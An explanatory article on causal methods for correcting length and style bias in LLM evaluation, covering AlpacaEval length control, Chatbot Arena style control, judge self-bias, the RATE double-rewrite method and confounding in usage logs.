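100 × average over x of logistic(θ_m − θ_b + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x)

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the tested model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The log-odds are −0.4 + 0.76 = 0.36, which gives a win rate of 59%. Without the length term, the log-odds are −0.4, so the length-controlled win rate is 40%.

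A model still scores exactly 50% against itself, and two models' win rates against each other still add up to 100%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing by length, lose these properties.

Length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models (P = 0.07 for the improvement). The human ranking had no length adjustment of its own, so this suggests that the judge valued length more than people did. Dubois and colleagues also asked models to be concise or detailed and compared their win rates:

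| Model | Ordinary: concise | Ordinary: no request | Ordinary: detailed | Controlled: concise | Controlled: no request | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |

The control almost removed the differences for Mixtral and greatly reduced them for GPT-4 Turbo. For the older GPT-4, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 13.8 percentage points to 12.2. The remaining gap is not necessarily a failure of the control, because a model that tries to be concise may leave out something useful.

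An attacker can exploit the regression by making length and quality inseparable. The attacker keeps the answers that are about as long as the baseline's and much better, and cuts the rest to a few characters. Every short answer is then bad, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts many wins at equal length. This raised the win rate of a set of GPT-4 answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues therefore penalise large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first. The penalty reduced the manipulated win rate to 12.2%. The underlying problem is a lack of overlap, since the altered data contain no bad answers of normal length.

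### Why equal length is not equal quality

Dubois and colleagues describe their estimate as a *controlled direct effect*, the effect of switching models with the mediator held at a fixed value. This effect can differ from a measure of quality without length bias, even when the judge has no length bias.

Suppose an answer consists of useful details and padding, which vary independently and with equal variance within each model's answers, and the judge's score is the number of useful details. Longer answers get higher scores because, on average, half of any extra length is useful detail. A regression of score on model and length will therefore give length a coefficient of 0.5.

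| Compared with the baseline, the model writes | Extra length | True difference in score | Difference after length control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 more details | 2 | 2 | 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 |
| 2 more units of padding | 2 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 × 2 = −1 |

Length control halves the real advantage of the model that gives more detailed answers. It also penalises the model that pads its answers, even though the padding didn't affect the judge's scores. Both results are correct for answers that happen to be equally long. They don't show how the judge would score the answers if someone shortened them, because a good editor would cut the padding first.

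The length coefficient has the same limitation. It is 0.5 in the example, but adding padding to an answer would leave the score unchanged, while adding a detail would change it by 1. Like "the effect of gaining 20 kilograms", "the effect of length" is vague because it doesn't specify what is added.

### Controlling votes for style

Chatbot Arena shows people two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt and asks which is better. It ranks the models with a *Bradley-Terry* regression, in which each model has a strength β and the log-odds that A beats B are β_A − β_B. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four style differences to the regression:

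log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ_1·Z_1 + γ_2·Z_2 + γ_3·Z_3 + γ_4·Z_4

The Z variables compare the two answers' lengths and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, Z is the difference between the answers' token counts divided by their sum, where a token is a word or piece of a word. A difference of 20 tokens therefore gives a Z of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

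Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features. With style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length is a mediator in a comparison of models, though Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang call it a possible confounder. They acknowledge that the analysis is observational and that a step-by-step explanation, for example, could make an answer both longer and better.

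Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds the number of emojis and the answer's tone, which a language model classifies, to the regression. Positive answers did better even when the regression left out formatting. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. If so, the user's request is a confounder, because it influences both the answer's tone and which tone the user will like. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a similar leaderboard that also controls for loading time.

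Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, apply the same style control to an automatic judge, GPT-4 Turbo, on a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts called Arena-Hard-Auto. To test it, they gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about style:

| Instruction | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
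| Use Markdown formatting | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid Markdown formatting | 37.5 | 39.9 |

With the style control applied, asking for more detail no longer raised the score, as intended. But asking for Markdown, which had hardly changed the ordinary score, now lowered the score by almost 7 points. This is probably because the style coefficients reflect how formatting relates to wins across many models, so the control can subtract a benefit that this model never received.

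Style control also raised the rank correlation between the automatic judge and human voters from 0.949 to 0.986. The human ranking was style-controlled too, so the result shows that the two rankings agree closely after the same adjustment, but not that the adjustment isolates quality.

### Clinicians' votes

Style matters less to the ranking in *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 1,571 votes from clinicians on answers to their own medical questions. The models' ratings with and without style control correlated at 0.96, although Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost first place when style was controlled.

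Preferred answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters against 3,804. But the regression coefficient for length was only 0.118 (95% confidence interval −0.073 to 0.322). Bold text had a positive coefficient (0.631) and lists a negative one (−0.399). The researchers conclude that length doesn't meaningfully affect perceived quality once other factors are held fixed. The interval is too wide to support that conclusion, because it includes effects nearly three times the estimate.

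The opposite signs for bold text and lists are also hard to interpret. The study counts every asterisk followed by a space as a list item, and bold text ends with two asterisks, often followed by a space. If the study applied this rule literally, it also counted much of the bold text as list items, which would make the two coefficients hard to separate.

### Adjusting for human ratings

If content confounds the effect of length, one remedy is to measure quality separately and adjust for it. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this to find out whether judges favour their own answers, a tendency known as *self-bias*. A judge that rates its own answers highly may be biased, or its answers may really be better. They therefore model the judge's score as

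constant + β·(human rating) + γ·(own answer) + λ·(answer by a related model) + error

The constant depends on the judge and on the quality being rated, such as helpfulness. The coefficient γ is how much higher a judge scores its own answers than others that people rated equally. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, so if people rate two answers 0.5, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.4 to the other.

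Nine language models answered 596 prompts and graded all 5,364 answers, and three people also rated each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings would predict, and they also favoured models from the same company. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The biases were small, but the differences between models were small too, and the gap of about 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was comparable to the self-bias.

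The judges also gave longer answers higher scores, but this association nearly disappeared after adjustment for the human ratings. Adding length to the regression left the estimates of self-bias almost unchanged. The longer answers may have been better, or people and judges may share a taste for length. The regression can't distinguish these explanations because it uses human ratings as its measure of quality.

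Human ratings are also imperfect. Agreement between raters, corrected for chance, averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If GPT-4o's answers were better in ways that these ratings missed, some of its apparent bias toward its own answers would be good judgment. Spiliopoulou and colleagues partly addressed this when they replaced the human ratings with other language models' scores and got similar results.

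### Rewriting twice

Rewriting answers is a more direct way to measure an attribute's effect on a score. But a language model asked to make an answer longer and change nothing else may also fix typos, tidy the formatting and change the tone. As with the restaurant reviews, these extra changes bias the estimate if their effects on the score don't average to zero.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, solve this by rewriting the text twice. They ask GPT-4o to reverse the attribute, then to reverse it again. They compare the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. GPT-4o has rewritten both texts, so any other changes it tends to make affect both.

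To see why this works, let W be the attribute, Z everything that the rewriter preserves and ξ everything that it may change by accident. Two assumptions are needed:

- The accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Whether GPT-4o makes a text longer or shorter, it replaces ξ with a new value from the same distribution.
- The reward is a sum, R = g(W, Z) + h(ξ), so the value of the accidental changes doesn't depend on the attribute or on anything that the rewriter preserves.

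Both parts may also depend on the prompt, which stays the same. For a text that starts with W = 1, the comparisons are:

original − first rewrite = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ) − h(ξ′)

second rewrite − first rewrite = g(1, Z) − g(0, Z) + h(ξ″) − h(ξ′)

Here ξ′ and ξ″ are the accidental features of the two rewrites. They come from the same distribution, so h(ξ″) − h(ξ′) averages to zero, leaving only the effect of the attribute. In the single-rewrite comparison, h(ξ) − h(ξ′) does not average to zero if the rewriter tends to improve the text. For texts that start with W = 0, the order of subtraction is reversed.

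Reber and colleagues tested this with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. Two of the reviews got these rewards:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Effect, one rewrite | Effect, two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

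The difference between the two originals is −2.4, which wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel is bad. Using one rewrite gives an average of −1.0, because GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked. Using two rewrites gives −0.05. In the full experiment, the first two estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero.

A second test used a classifier that rates how positive a text is, so its scores should not depend on length. The researchers varied how often positive reviews were also long. As this correlation increased, the naive difference rose sharply and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, but the RATE estimate hardly changed.

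### Is length bias mostly an illusion?

For several widely used reward models, RATE estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than the naive comparison, and larger effects of sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the reported "length bias" of reward models may mainly come from naive evaluations. They also examined a reward model that its developers had trained to remove biases such as length. It improved on the original less than it had seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

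The paper lists eight randomly chosen answers from a forum for simple explanations, with their rewards before and after rewriting for length. We can use these rewards to compare the methods. On average, the longer versions score 0.014 higher in the naive comparison, 0.019 higher with one rewrite and 0.002 higher with two. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but the drop from one rewrite to two is large.

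Some of that drop may instead occur because the second comparison involves a smaller difference in length than the first. In one example, GPT-4o lengthens a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives by adding explanations, and some of these remain when it shortens the list again. The smaller difference in length would give a smaller effect even if length strongly raised the reward model's score. Dividing each effect by the change in length would help separate the two possible causes.

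The assumption about direction is also doubtful for length. If GPT-4o adds headings whenever it lengthens a text and removes them whenever it shortens one, the errors don't cancel, and RATE's estimate includes the effect of the headings. The estimate is best understood as the effect of lengthening texts the way GPT-4o does. Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines the attribute. They also found texts for which an attribute made no sense. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes positive and then negative again, GPT-4o produced the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

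RATE's results are compatible with the large effect of verbosity in AlpacaEval. The two studies tested different scoring models, and a model that tries to be detailed from the start can add information, which a rewriter told to change only the length would avoid. Neither study separately measured the effect of padding, which developers need to know if they worry that training will reward it.

### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

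An edit can change a language model's output even if it has no side effects that a reader would notice. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the gender-swap result is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

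Some researchers argue that every edit is a *compound treatment* because it changes both the attribute and the wording that expresses it. They therefore compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the tokens, since larger paraphrases have larger effects. On one medical question, the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrase rose from 5% to 60%.

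With this baseline, they repeated an earlier study that had found language models to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, all of them for expressive language and the smaller of two models. The procedure can detect strong effects. When asked whether the patient was male, the smaller model changed its answer in 87% of cases after the gender was swapped.

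Measures that ignore the direction of a change can miss a consistent bias, so an attribute can have an effect even when the result is no larger than the baseline. Suppose any change of wording moves the log-odds of an answer up or down by 1 at random, and swapping the gender also lowers them by 0.3. The swap then changes the log-odds by either +0.7 or −1.3. The average size of the change is 1, the same as for a paraphrase, but the average change is −0.3 instead of 0.

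Yang and colleagues found a case of this kind in short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of choosing "professor" by about 0.5. But swapping the gender changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did.

These experiments tested models' answers, but automatic judges are language models too, so the same caution applies to their scores. Random effects of wording inflate the average size of a score change, but they cancel out in an average difference in scores, such as RATE's, and only make it less precise. Consistent effects don't cancel out, and RATE removes them only if they are equal in both rewrites.

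### When users choose the model

Chatbot Arena assigns models to users, but in the records of most real services, users choose the model themselves, and their reasons for choosing it may also affect their ratings. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries highly.

Suppose half of all readers prefer short summaries and half prefer long ones, and 90% of each group choose the model that suits them.

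| | Short-summary model | Long-summary model |
|---|---|---|
| Rating by readers who prefer short | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Rating by readers who prefer long | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average in the usage log | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Average if everyone used it | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The wrong model ranks first in the log. Adjusting for the text of the summary would not correct the ranking, because most of the people who rated short summaries had chosen them.

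Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The other is a simulator, which reruns any of the models on stored requests. They prove that the experiment and the simulator together identify how well each model would do on a request x:

E[Y | X = x, do(A = a)] = average of r(x, M), with M drawn from the simulator for model a

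Here A is the model, M is its output, Y is the user's rating, and r(x, m) is the average rating of output m for request x in the experiment. Randomisation makes users' tastes unrelated to the model they get. The output depends only on the request and the model, so tastes are also unrelated to the output, and r is not confounded. The simulator then supplies the outputs that r is applied to.

Randomisation alone identifies the average rating of each model in the experiment. The simulator is useful in practice because it can use ratings of one model's outputs to help evaluate similar outputs from another. The log can improve only the precision of the estimates.

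They tested several ways of using the log on summaries of 48 news articles by 20 models. A language model graded the summaries, and the researchers simulated four types of reader and their choices. The table shows *regret*, the average loss in rating from using the recommended model instead of the best one, with 2,000 log entries:

| Ratings from the experiment | Experiment only | Log only | Both, pooled |
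|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |

The log helped when the experiment was tiny but not when it had 200 randomised ratings. The log alone did as well as the pooled method, so the simulated confounding was apparently too mild to cause many bad recommendations. Relying on the log would be much riskier if confounding were as strong as in the example above.

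In estimates of each model's average rating, a doubly robust correction reduced the log-only method's error from 0.048 to 0.039 but raised the experiment-only method's error from 0.084 to 0.161. The correction weights each randomised rating by the number of models, so with a small experiment the noise it adds can exceed the bias it removes.

The theorem assumes that the user's tastes affect the output only through the recorded request and the choice of model. This assumption is reasonable for a single request with all its inputs stored. In a longer conversation, a user who wants shorter answers can ask for them, and the output then depends on the user's tastes as well as on the model.
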